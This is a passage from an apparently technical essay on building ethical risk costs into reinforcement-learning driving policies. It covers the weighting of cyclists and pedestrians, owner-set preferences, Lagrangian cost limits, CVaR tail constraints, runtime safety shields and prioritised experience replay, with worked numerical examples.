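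Defenders of extra protection reply that the starting point is unequal. Cyclists and pedestrians already adapt to the danger from motor vehicles by giving up routes or staying off the road after dark. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* describes its proposal as making cars adapt to vulnerable people instead, and denies that this values cyclists' safety more highly. On this view, the weight corrects an imbalance caused partly by how people drive now.

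The best objection to this reply is that a weight based on the type of road user treats passengers like drivers. A child in the back of a car has created no more danger than a cyclist has. The driver following behind in the overtaking example also gains nothing from the automated car's trip.

The condition that harm to other groups must not exceed its current level answers part of the objection. If automated cars brake and keep their distance better than people do, they will cause fewer injuries among car occupants, and a regulator can give up part of that reduction to protect cyclists. Car occupants as a group are then no worse off than today, though an individual may still be hurt in a crash that equal weights would have avoided. If there is no such reduction, extra protection has to come from slower trips. Slower trips seem fairer in any case, since the people in the automated car benefit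 from the speed.

A driving policy can be more cautious around some people without giving them a larger weight. The expert group suggests giving young children more room because their movements are hard to predict. A good forecast for a child has a wide spread, which raises the collision probability and makes the car keep further away. This doesn't value the child's life differently, so it doesn't conflict with the German ban on distinctions by age, which concerns unavoidable accidents. Designers should use the forecast for this extra caution wherever they can, because others can check a forecast against what children actually do.

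### Whether owners may choose

Drivers today decide, within the law, how cautiously to pass a cyclist, and some philosophers would let the owners of automated cars do the same. Evans and colleagues give the most careful argument for some partiality. A passenger may see the car as acting on her behalf, and so expect it to favour her and her family, especially when they could die. In their view, the car must weigh this expectation against other considerations, including the welfare of everyone else.

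The German commission's concern for autonomy is also a reason to let owners set the weights. The commission worries that a programmer who decides life-and-death cases in advance takes a moral choice away from the person in the car, and it rejects any duty to sacrifice one's own life for others. A setting would give the owner control over that choice. But an owner who picks it at the dealership also decides in advance, without seeing the situation, so it would not restore the judgement in the moment that the commission values in a human driver.

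The main argument against letting owners set the weights is that other people bear the consequences. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, which gives manufacturers a reason to sell such cars and leaves weaker road users with more risk. Suppose each owner can remove one unit of risk from themselves by adding three units to others. Every owner has a reason to do it, but if they all do, the total risk rises. A pedestrian who never drives bears the added risk without getting any of the protection.

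Those who favour letting owners choose the weights can argue that people will refuse to buy a car that does not put them first and will keep driving themselves, which may be worse for pedestrians. Surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues support this worry. But a car may be able to protect others with only a small increase in its own risk. In simulations of 683 scenes at junctions, merges and on a motorway, Tolksdorf and colleagues compared a car that minimised only its own risk with one that minimised everyone's. The second car took on about 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The other road users in these simulations did not react to the car, so the figures could differ in real traffic.

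The argument from personal agency is also much weaker for robotaxis, whose passengers neither own nor configure the car. The operator would choose the setting, and it would want faster trips for commercial reasons.

A possible compromise is to let owners make the car more cautious around pedestrians and cyclists than the law requires, but never less. However, a car that waits longer behind a cyclist may put the driver behind it at greater risk, and that driver had no say in the setting. A regulator would have to test how each setting affects everyone nearby, perhaps against a fixed limit on individual risk or on the total harm a policy may cause. Owners could safely have much more freedom over comfort and how much delay they tolerate, as long as tolerating less delay never made the car pass people more closely.

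Owner settings are also harder to build into a learned policy than into a planner that compares paths while driving. The owner could change a weight in a planner before setting off, but the weights in a policy like Li and Okhrin's act only during training, so the developer would have to train either a separate policy for each setting or one policy that takes the setting as an input.

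## Putting the cost into training: penalties, limits and rare disasters

Once someone has chosen the weights, the developer must decide how the ethical cost enters training. One design subtracts the cost from the reward, so the policy can accept more danger in exchange for speed at a fixed rate. The other leaves the reward unchanged and caps the expected total cost. Li and Okhrin used a cap in their agent, EthicAR, and trained a version with a subtracted cost for comparison.

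### A price or a limit

With a subtracted cost, or penalty, the policy maximises the expected sum of

reward − k × cost

where k is the price of danger. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist, and overtaking earns 1.2 points more reward than waiting. The total ethical cost is 1.0 if the car overtakes and 0.2 if it waits. Overtaking then pays whenever k is below 1.2/0.8, or 1.5.

*Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a single reward of this kind, covering safety, progress, comfort and the software's own uncertainty. Such a reward is difficult to design because the designer has to set the penalty weight before seeing what behaviour it produces. In the example, a policy trained with a weight of 1.4 always overtakes and one trained with 1.6 always waits. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in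 Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object that the policy with the best weighted sum need not be the safest, so violations continue. That is true, though a limit above zero also permits some violations.

The capped version is a constrained Markov decision process, a learning problem with a reward to maximise and a cost to keep under a limit:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to D(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ η

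Here π is the policy, rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over many drives. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later steps count less, and η is the cost limit. Developers usually solve the problem through its Lagrangian, which turns the limit back into a price:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

The multiplier λ is the Lagrange multiplier. While λ stays fixed, the term λη is constant, so optimizing the policy is the same problem as under a penalty with k = λ. The two designs therefore differ mainly in whether the developer picks the penalty weight k or the limit η, much as a government can either tax pollution or cap it. In theory, every achievable limit has a matching λ. In practice, setting a limit has the advantage that training searches for λ automatically.

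Li and Okhrin report results for their penalty version with only one set of penalty weights. A poor result for it may be due to badly chosen weights rather than a flaw in the design, and only a comparison across several sets of weights could distinguish the two.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a multiplier, combined with separate networks that estimate danger at intersections.

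### How the multiplier finds the price

After each round of training, the software compares the estimated cost with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(D − η))

where α is the step size. The table applies this rule to the cyclist example with a limit of 0.6, a starting multiplier of 1.0 and a step size of 0.5, and assumes that the policy switches at once to whichever choice scores better.

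| Round | Multiplier | Better choice | Expected cost | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | overtake | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | overtake | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | overtake | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | wait | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 | overtake | 1.0 | +0.2 |

From the third round on, the multiplier swings between 1.4 and 1.6 and the policy swings with it. Li, Yuan and colleagues warn that unsuitable step sizes can cause such oscillations. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report a worse failure in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. In one run with an adjusting multiplier, a simulated four-legged robot scored 2,715 partway through training, but its final policy scored −628. Three runs with a fixed multiplier averaged 2,656, so Tetteh and Fleming fixed the multiplier for their main experiments, which amounts to going back to a penalty.

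Smaller steps help, but they slow learning. Li, Yuan and colleagues start their multiplier at 1.0 and use a step size of 0.0001. Under the rule above, raising the multiplier from 1.0 to 1.5 would take 12,500 updates if the cost stayed 0.4 over the limit. Li and Okhrin do not report their step size.

If the policy changes gradually and chooses partly at random, the multiplier can settle near 1.5 while the car overtakes about half the time. The average cost is then exactly 0.6. This correctly solves the problem the designer posed, because a policy that always waited would leave part of its allowance unused. But it also means that chance determines which cyclists get a close pass, even when their situations are the same. A designer who finds the close pass unacceptable needs a limit on each manoeuvre, such as the maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner.

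### From observation to steering

At each decision, EthicAR receives a list of 61 numbers. Five describe the car: its distance from each edge of the road, its speed, its angle to the road and how fast it is turning. Eight describe two points ahead on the route. The other 48 describe the eight vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists nearest to the car.

The list omits some things the cost depends on. Harm depends on mass, but nothing in the observation separates a lorry from a small car, or a pedestrian from a cyclist, except how they move. The observation also has no room for a fifth pedestrian at a busy crossing. Li and Okhrin assume that a separate system supplies accurate positions, so the policy isn't trained on cases where a camera has missed somebody.

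The observation then enters a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a running summary of earlier observations. A single observation gives a cyclist's current speed but not whether the cyclist has been slowing down or drifting towards the centre of the lane.

EthicAR learns by soft actor-critic, a method that trains two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy, and it produces a probability distribution over manoeuvres. The critics estimate the reward and the cost that will follow from each manoeuvre. Training makes the actor favour manoeuvres with a high value of

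estimated reward − λ × estimated cost + a bonus for randomness

The bonus keeps the policy trying alternatives. Soft actor-critic also trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate, because a policy trained to maximize estimated reward tends to favor actions whose reward is overestimated. For cost, underestimates are the dangerous mistake, so the same precaution would mean using the higher of two estimates.

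The actor outputs a planning time of up to 2 seconds, a sideways offset of up to 2.25 m from the reference path and a target speed of up to 80 km/h. As printed, the offset is never negative, so the car could move to only one side of that path.

A planner turns these three numbers into a path, using a fourth-degree polynomial in time along the road and a fifth-degree one across it. The path starts from the car's current motion and ends with no acceleration and no sideways movement. For a car that is driving straight and moves sideways by a distance w in T seconds, the sideways position after t seconds is

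d(t) = w(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), with s = t/T

Moving 1 m sideways in 2 seconds produces a peak acceleration of 1.4 m/s² and a peak jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, of 7.5 m/s³. Moving the same distance in 1 second raises these to 5.8 m/s² and 60 m/s³. Li and Okhrin associate reduced comfort with a jerk of 1 to 3 m/s³, so even the gentler move would be noticeable.

Two controllers then follow the path. A PID controller sets the acceleration from the error in speed, the error's running total and its rate of change. The Stanley controller, named after a Stanford car that won a race for driverless vehicles, sets the steering angle to

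heading error + arctan(k × sideways error / speed)

where k is now a tuning constant. With k = 1 per second and the car half a metre off its path, the second term is about 11 degrees at 9 km/h and 3 degrees at 36 km/h, so the correction is gentler at higher speeds.

The ethical cost is calculated from the planned path, so it doesn't include tracking errors. If the plan passes a cyclist with 10 cm to spare, a tracking error of 10 cm is enough for contact.

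### The trade already inside the reward

Training maximises EthicAR's reward alongside the cost limit, and this reward also includes a value for hitting people. Each drive ends with one of four reward values.

| How the drive ends | Points |
|---|---|
| Arriving at the destination | +25 |
| Leaving the road | −15 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −10 |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | −15 |

Until then, the car earns 0.7 times a speed term plus 0.1 times the distance travelled in each simulated step of 0.1 seconds. The speed term is 1 at the desired speed and falls in proportion to the car's deviation from that speed. With distance in metres and a desired speed of 36 km/h, a car that keeps to that speed earns 0.8 points per step, or 8 points per second. The penalty for hitting a cyclist therefore cancels slightly less than two seconds of driving at the desired speed.

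These penalties also trade off one person's safety against another's, but more crudely than the ethical cost does. They ignore severity, so a bump at 5 km/h and an impact at 60 km/h both incur a 15-point penalty. Leaving the road without touching anyone incurs the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian.

The ratio of 15 to 10 also overstates how much extra protection pedestrians and cyclists get from the reward. A collision ends the drive, so the car also loses all later reward. With ten seconds of driving and the arrival bonus still to come, that is 105 points before discounting. The total loss is then 120 points for hitting a cyclist and 115 for hitting a vehicle, a ratio of 1.04. One second before arrival, the totals are 48 and 43, so the incentive to avoid a collision is weaker near the end of a trip than at the start.

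The reward encourages speed less than it appears to. A car at half the desired speed earns half as much per second from the speed term but takes twice as long, so the total over a fixed route is the same. Waiting behind a cyclist reduces the total only because later rewards count for less or the simulated drive may end first. How strongly the reward encourages overtaking therefore depends partly on the discount factor, which Li and Okhrin do not report.

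The final term penalises jerk:

−0.005 × n × (sum of jerk over the plan's n steps)

A 2-second plan with a steady jerk of 1 m/s³ loses 2 points. The jerk penalty counts only jerk along the road, so it penalizes hard braking for a pedestrian but not a sharp swerve, regardless of the swerve's effect on passengers.

### What a limit of 0.6 allows

Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR with cost limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. These limits cap a discounted sum of average risks, differences in risk and worst harms, each multiplied by 3.33. Li and Okhrin do not derive the limits from an injury rate, and they would be hard to convert into one.

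In the earlier three-person example, overtaking carries about a 0.6 percent chance of a serious injury. With an exponent of 1 on the worst harm, its ethical cost is 0.306 × 3.33, or 1.02, so a single such step exceeds all three limits.

Another problem is that the harm curve never falls below 0.011. At that value, the worst harm adds 0.037 to the cost at each step, or 3.7 over ten seconds before discounting, so the cost would exceed every limit even in perfectly calm traffic. But Li and Okhrin report costs close to zero at most steps, so their code presumably uses a larger exponent or counts harm only when a collision is possible.

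Discounting also changes what the limit permits. On a long drive, a limit of 0.6 allows a steady cost of 0.006 per step if the discount factor is 0.99, but 0.03 per step if it is 0.95. A policy trained with the lower discount factor could therefore be five times as dangerous at each step and still meet the same limit.

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a cost that is easier to interpret, the probability of a safety violation, which it estimates with a learned model of how traffic develops. Most violations injure nobody, so this still isn't an injury rate. A developer who prefers the ethical cost could test the trained policy in many scenes and publish the expected number of serious injuries per million kilometres alongside the limit on that cost.

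Because the limit applies to an average over drives, low costs on easy drives can offset high costs on dangerous ones. Suppose that 90 drives out of 100 involve no pedestrians or cyclists and have a cost of 0.1 each, while the 10 that involve a cyclist have a cost of 5.1 each. The average is exactly 0.6. A policy trained mostly on roads with few cyclists can therefore meet its limit while driving dangerously around them.

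Separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle occupants, each with its own multiplier, would prevent this. They would also give a regulator a standard closer to the group-by-group one that the European Commission's expert group proposed. But training would have to set the cyclist multiplier from the few drives that include cyclists, so it would be noisier.

### Limits set from a user's appetite for risk

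Li, Yuan and colleagues set the limit according to the user's preference. Their simulated car joins a motorway from a slip road, and their cost counts collisions, risky behaviour and pointless decisions, such as steering to the right after the car has merged.

They compute the limit with fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to several categories. The inputs are traffic density, from 0.5 to 1, and the risk level the user accepts, from 0 to 100 percent. A density of 0.57 is partly low and partly medium, and a risk level of 45 percent is partly conservative and partly neutral. Rules then link these categories to a small, medium or large limit. A conservative user in heavy traffic gets a small limit, and a neutral user in light traffic gets a large one. (For an aggressive user in light traffic, the text and the table of rules differ, and the table's entry, a large limit, fits the pattern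 better.) In this example, the rules support a small limit with strength 0.25, a medium one with 0.35 and a large one with 0.65. Combining the three and taking the centre of the resulting area gives a limit of 0.0595, on a scale that ends at 0.1.

Their tests suggest that such a setting may have little value. They trained policies with limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, and 0.01 gave the best results for both cost and reward. Large limits made training unstable and substantially raised the average cost, while the reward hardly changed. A user who asked for a bolder car would have exposed everyone to more danger for almost no benefit. The tests didn't include pedestrians or cyclists, for whom a bolder setting would matter most.

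### Why an average limit tolerates rare disasters

Suppose 99 drives out of 100 have a total cost of 0.5 and the remaining one has a cost of 10. The average is

(99 × 0.5 + 10) / 100 = 0.595

This policy meets a limit of 0.6, so the multiplier falls slightly, which reduces the penalty for danger. A policy with a cost of 0.595 on every drive would produce the same update because, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, the update depends only on the average cost.

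One remedy is to cap the probability of a bad drive. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does this by limiting value at risk, the cost that only a chosen fraction of drives exceed. If the designer lets 2 percent of drives cost more than 0.6, the policy above meets the limit, since only 1 percent do. It would still meet the limit if each of those drives cost 1,000. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) criticizes value at risk for ignoring how severe the worst outcomes are.

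Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take account of it, because it is the average cost of the worst drives. The worst 10 of the 100 drives include one that costs 10 and nine that cost 0.5, so their average is 1.45, well over a limit of 0.6. For the worst fraction a, a convenient formula is

CVaR = min over t of [t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / a]

where C is the total cost of a drive and t is a trial threshold. With a = 0.1 and t = 0.5, this gives 0.5 + (0.01 × 9.5)/0.1, or 1.45 again. Training can adjust t along with the multiplier. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), the software first updates the policy with t and the multiplier fixed, then runs the new policy and updates the other two.

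That paper applies CVaR to a quantity measured at each step, such as speed, so it limits the worst moments rather than the worst drives. This may be the better choice for protecting a cyclist, because one terrible second can barely change the total for an otherwise calm drive.

A tail limit helps only if training can meet it, and Tetteh and Fleming found that it often cannot. They tested five standard methods on simulated robots that had to reach targets among hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Many of the policies also broke the limit on average cost. One method kept its average cost to 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, and it performed poorly at the task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for the best methods.

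They then tried four stronger kinds of constraint, including two that used CVaR. On one navigation task, the robots' return fell towards zero as the penalties grew, but the cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130. The results were much better on four tasks where robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. A CVaR method kept the worst tenth within budget in every run on three of these tasks, and in single-run comparisons an ordinary multiplier with a stricter average limit also produced safe policies.

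Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably be both safe and successful. A robot that runs a little slower still gets most of its reward, but one surrounded by hazards may have to touch some of them to make progress. Driving behind a cyclist is probably closer to the first case, since waiting is safe and loses little. Getting through a crowded crossing may be closer to the second. The study included no driving, so this is only an analogy, and most of the study's results rest on three training runs.

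### Learning the whole range of outcomes

A policy needs critics that predict more than the average return if it is to avoid manoeuvres with a small chance of a very bad outcome. In distributional reinforcement learning, a critic predicts a set of quantiles, such as the values that a manoeuvre's return has a 5, 15 or 25 percent chance of falling below.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, train such critics for crossings without traffic lights. Their policy prefers the action whose worst predicted returns have the highest average. Suppose crossing now gives a return of 10 nine times out of ten and −50 otherwise, while waiting always gives 3. Crossing has the higher overall average, 4 against 3, but its worst tenth averages −50, so a policy that ranks actions by their worst tenth would wait.

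They also train several critics on different parts of the experience and measure how much the critics' estimates of the worst outcomes differ. If three critics estimate the worst-case return at −4, −5 and −9, the standard deviation is about 2.2. A larger standard deviation suggests that the policy has had less training in similar situations. Li, Yu and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method balances safety and efficiency better than other safe-learning methods, including in unfamiliar situations.

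They use the tail of the return, which combines every objective in the reward. A low return can come from hitting a cyclist or from crossing very slowly, and a policy can raise it by fixing either. Tetteh and Fleming avoid this problem by predicting the distribution of the cost separately. They use critics that predict 16 quantiles of the cost, and penalise the average of the highest four.

Even these critics can miss a rare disaster. With 16 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest lies at about the 97th percentile. In the example of 99 drives at 0.5 and one at 10, an accurate critic would therefore put all 16 at 0.5. Serious injuries happen on far fewer than one in a hundred real drives, so adding quantiles alone would not solve the problem.

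A cost based on risk helps if the collision estimate detects close passes, but Li and Okhrin's two-stage method does not detect them reliably. Training the critics also requires enough examples of dangerous moments, so EthicAR replays these more often than ordinary ones.

### Checks while driving

Training changes what a policy usually does but cannot rule out a dangerous action. A runtime check examines each action before the car carries it out and replaces any that looks unsafe.

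The check in the merging study, called an action shield, first simulates the proposed action and predicts where the car will be five steps later. If the car would then be too close to another vehicle, the shield makes it slow down instead. If the car has already merged and tries to steer right, the shield keeps it going as it is. The table gives results for heavy traffic, from 400 test drives per method.

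| Training method | Average cost | Collision rate | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.44 | 1.0% | 11.59 s |
| Multiplier | 0.23 | 0.3% | 12.08 s |
| Multiplier and shield | 0.02 | 1.0% | 12.33 s |
| Multiplier, shield and multi-step learning | 0.02 | 0.3% | 11.87 s |

The multiplier halved the cost, and the shield removed most of the rest. Part of the second reduction was automatic, because the cost counts pointless steering, which the shield forbids. Although the shield lowered the cost, the collision rate was higher with it than with the multiplier alone. But 1.0 percent of 400 drives is four collisions and 0.3 percent is about one, so chance could explain all the differences. A standard method called PPO, with neither multiplier nor shield, matched the lowest collision rate in heavy traffic but had a rate of 1.8 percent in medium traffic, compared with 0.5 percent for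 the full method.

A shield that operates during training may also leave gaps in what the policy learns. Li, Yuan and colleagues store the replacement action and its result in the training data, so the policy learns little about what the unsafe action it proposed would have caused. It may then always need the shield.

Li, Yu and colleagues use a control barrier function, a more mathematical kind of check. It defines a quantity h that is positive when the car is safe, such as the distance to another road user beyond a required minimum. In its basic form, the check allows only actions that satisfy

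h(next step) ≥ (1 − k) × h(now)

with k between 0 and 1. If k is 0.2 and the car has 10 m to spare, it must still have at least 8 m after one step and 6.4 m after two. The margin shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller and never reaches zero, provided that the model of everyone's movement is right. Li, Yu and colleagues make the check stricter when their critics are uncertain and looser when they are confident, so that the car does not brake needlessly in familiar traffic.

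A check that allows no risk can leave the car with no permitted action, which is the freezing robot problem again. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* therefore lets its safety filter accept a small CVaR at each step, up to a cap, and penalises any use of that allowance.

Runtime checks can also override the weights that the designer chose for different people in training, even at the most dangerous moments. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) describes a barrier function that uses only relative distance. Such a function treats a cyclist and a van at the same distance alike, although the cyclist would be hurt far more. The merging study's shield slows the car whether or not somebody is close behind. Using the same estimates of collision probability and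 harm in the check would keep it consistent with training, but the car would have to calculate them fast enough to act on while driving.

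## Replaying rare dangerous moments

A critic that estimates future cost can learn about danger only from the dangerous moments in its training data, which may be rare. Li and Okhrin found that their ethical cost stayed close to zero at most steps, with an occasional spike. They therefore sampled the moments with spikes more often during training.

### Why random replay is not enough

Like most methods of its kind, EthicAR's learning method keeps a replay buffer, a store of past steps. Each entry records what the car observed and did, the reward and cost that followed, and what it observed next. For each update, the software draws a batch of entries and adjusts the networks to fit them, so it can use a rare experience more than once. In ordinary replay, every entry is equally likely to be drawn.

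If one step in 1,000 is dangerous and a batch holds 256 steps, the average batch contains 0.26 dangerous steps, and 77 percent of batches contain none. Most updates therefore move the cost critic's predictions towards zero. A dangerous step raises them sharply, but later batches can undo much of the increase, because adjusting a neural network for one situation also changes its estimates for similar ones.

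If the critic predicts almost no cost, raising the Lagrange multiplier does little, because it multiplies a number close to zero.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) gives an example of such a critic. The critic learned from a fixed set of simulated highway drives, half by a trained policy and half by one that acted at random. When only the final unsafe position carried a cost, it predicted almost no cost anywhere else, even where the car was already dangerously close to other vehicles.

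Cost estimates can also be too low because training tends to pick actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) counters this by pooling the quantiles predicted by several cost critics and discarding the lowest. It also describes a method by Gao and colleagues that stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them to make the critic's estimates more cautious.

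### Priority from prediction error

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed drawing a step more often when the critic predicted it badly. They measure this with the temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's estimate before a step and a better-informed estimate after it. For cost, the error is

δ = c + γ × Q(next) − Q(now)

where c is the cost of the step, γ is the discount factor, and the two Q values are the critic's estimates of total future cost. Suppose the critic predicts a total of 0.1, but the step itself costs 1.0 and the critic then expects another 0.3. With γ at 0.99, the error is about 1.2.

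The priority p of a step is the size of its error plus a small constant. The chance of drawing step i is

Pᵢ = pᵢ^α / (sum of p^α over all stored steps)

When α is 0, every step is equally likely to be replayed, as in ordinary replay, and when α is 1, a step's chance of being replayed is proportional to its priority. Schaul and colleagues use a value in between, because always choosing the largest error would train the network on a narrow set of steps. In a coarse search on eight video games, 0.6 worked best. New steps enter the buffer with the highest priority because their errors are still unknown.

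Drawing some steps more often also changes the average that the critic learns. To correct for this, the software multiplies each update by an importance weight

wᵢ = (1 / (N Pᵢ))^β

where N is the number of stored steps. A β of 1 removes the bias completely. Schaul and colleagues start at 0.4 and raise β to 1 by the end of training, since they expect the bias to matter most then.

Prioritised replay raised the median score of a strong learning method on 57 Atari games from 111 to 128 percent of human performance. A smaller experiment, closer to the problem of rare danger, trained a network to recognise all ten handwritten digits after removing 99 percent of the training examples for five of them. Prioritised sampling did nearly as well as giving errors on the rare digits 100 times the weight, which relied on knowing about the imbalance.

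The rare digits stayed equally rare throughout training, but dangerous moments become rarer as a driving policy improves.

### Combining reward errors and cost errors

EthicAR predicts reward and cost separately, so each step has two errors. Li and Okhrin combine them as

priority = w_r × |reward error| + w_c × |cost error|

with w_r = r / (1 + r) and w_c = 1 / (1 + r). Here r is the size of the reward error divided by the size of the cost error, limited to between 0.2 and 5. (Their printed ratio has no absolute values, probably by oversight. Without them, any two errors with opposite signs would give a ratio of 0.2.)

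The larger error gets the larger weight, up to five times the other. The table uses invented errors.

| | Dangerous step | Ordinary step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost error | 4 | 0.01 |
| Ratio before the limits | 0.125 | 50 |
| Ratio used | 0.2 | 5 |
| Weight on reward error | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Weight on cost error | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Priority | 3.42 | 0.42 |

With an exponent of 0.6, training draws the dangerous step (3.42/0.42)^0.6, or about 3.5, times as often as the ordinary one. If one step in 1,000 is dangerous, a batch of 256 holds about 0.9 dangerous steps on average instead of 0.26. The share of batches with none falls from 77 to 41 percent. Li and Okhrin do not report their exponents or batch size, so the effect in their training may have been larger or smaller.

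The importance weights reduce this extra emphasis. When β is 0.4, each draw of the dangerous step counts 0.6 times as much as a draw of the ordinary one, so the dangerous step's total influence is about 2.1 times as great. When β reaches 1, each draw counts only 0.28 times as much, and the total influence is the same as in ordinary replay. Learning is still steadier, because several small adjustments replace one large one, and large updates can disrupt a neural network.

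The rule also compares reward errors directly with cost errors, although the two have different scales. Arriving at the destination earns 25 points, so an unexpected arrival can produce a reward error well above 4. A harmless step with a reward error of 4 and a cost error of 0.01 would get a priority of about 3.3, nearly as high as the dangerous step. If such steps are common, they will displace dangerous steps from the batches. Dividing each error by its typical size before combining them would reduce the problem.

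### Surprising moments and harmful ones

Prioritised replay samples steps more often when the critics predicted them badly, whether or not they were harmful. If the car is about to hit a cyclist and the critics predict both the reward and the large cost to within 0.05, that step gets a priority of 0.05. Training then samples it less than a third as often as the ordinary step in the table.

That makes sense for the critics, which have little left to learn from the step, but the policy may not yet have learned how to avoid the collision. Li and Okhrin use prioritised replay to update both, so the policy trains most often on steps where the critics' estimates, which it relies on to improve, are least accurate.

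Replay also cannot emphasize danger that the cost leaves out, such as the close passes that Li and Okhrin's two-stage method scores as zero. Once the critic has learned to predict no risk for a close pass, the pass produces no prediction error, and training treats it like any other uneventful step.

The cost is therefore sparse partly because of how it is calculated. With the Gaussian integral, many more steps would have a nonzero cost, and the cost would rise gradually as the car came closer. This might improve the policy's learning more than changing the sampling would, and it would also correct the underlying error.

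### Noise and outdated priorities

Replay can't eliminate some prediction errors. Suppose a type of pass brings a penalty of either 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the car can't tell which from what it observes. The best prediction is 2, so every replay produces an error of 2, and the priority stays high although the critic has nothing more to learn. Li and Okhrin's training probably includes cases like this, because the random noise they add to the paths of pedestrians and cyclists can determine whether the collision probability is zero.

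*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) proposes prioritizing experiences by epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more learning could remove. On Atari games, this outperformed a standard method that learns quantiles. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) describes a simpler variant that uses the expected error instead of the error from a single occasion. In the example, the expected error is zero because errors of 2 and −2 cancel.

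These remedies could reduce safety if designers applied them only to the average cost. A cyclist who swerves without warning on one pass in 100 also looks like noise. Once the critic has learned the right average, the expected error is zero and training stops replaying the swerve more often. A critic meant to predict the worst outcomes would still need to train on it.

Priorities also go out of date because the software, to save computation, recalculates a step's error only when it draws that step. A step that looked unsurprising early in training can keep a low priority long after the networks have changed, and may drop out of the buffer before training uses it again. *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* (Pan, Mei and colleagues, 2020) identifies outdated priorities and insufficient coverage of the range of possible situations as the method's two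 main limitations.

Outdated priorities are a particular problem for learning to brake early. When the critic first trains on a near-collision, only the last step before it has a large error. After the critic learns from that step, the one before it has a large error too, but its stored priority is still low. Schaul and colleagues suggest raising the priority of the preceding step whenever the critic learns a lot from the one that follows, so that learning spreads back to earlier steps. EthicAR may need this less than other systems, because its cost already covers up to two seconds ahead.

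### How oversampling distorts cost estimates

Without importance weights, prioritised replay can make a cost estimate too high or too low. Pan and colleagues show that drawing examples in proportion to their error while minimising the squared error is equivalent to drawing them at random while minimising the cubed error. With random draws, minimising the squared error leads the critic to predict the average cost, but the cubed error gives more influence to outcomes far from the prediction, which are usually less common.

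Suppose a pass incurs a penalty of 4 one time in 100. The average penalty is 0.04, but uncorrected replay with an exponent of 1 minimises the cubed error, which gives an estimate of 0.37. If the pass incurs that penalty nine times in ten, the average is 3.6 and the estimate is 3.0. Uncorrected replay therefore exaggerates rare dangers and understates frequent ones. Lowering the exponent to 0.6 changes the estimates to 0.21 and 3.2, which are closer to the averages, but the estimate for the rare danger is still far too high.

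Exaggerating a rare danger makes the car more careful. If the estimated cost is five times the true cost, the car will also wait behind cyclists when it could pass safely, and anyone who inspects the estimates will get a false picture of the risk. Importance weights with β at 1 remove the distortion, provided that the stored priorities match the probabilities the software used to draw the steps.

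### Training without prioritised replay

Li and Okhrin tested how much prioritised replay contributes by training a version of EthicAR without it. During training, this version, the full agent and two others reached similar rewards, but only the full agent kept its average cost within the limit of 1.0 used in this comparison. They attribute the failure of the version without prioritised replay to costs being near zero at most steps. On unseen scenes, that version also exposed other road users to more risk on average than the full agent did.

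A few large spikes can push an agent's average cost over its limit even when its cost is nearly always close to zero. Ordinary replay seldom samples these spikes when training the critic, so Li and Okhrin's explanation is plausible.

Prioritised replay was not enough by itself, however. Another of the four agents used it without the LSTM that gives EthicAR a memory of recent observations. This agent's cost was fairly low but did not consistently stay within the limit. A dangerous moment may be hard to learn from if the network has no memory of what led up to it.

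The training curves cover only the loosest of the three limits, so they do not show that the full agent met the stricter ones during training. Li and Okhrin ran each agent several times from different random starting points but do not say how many times. They also removed the whole mechanism at once. A comparison with fixed weights on the two errors, or with priorities from the cost error alone, would have tested whether the changing weights contribute anything.

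### Choosing moments by their risk

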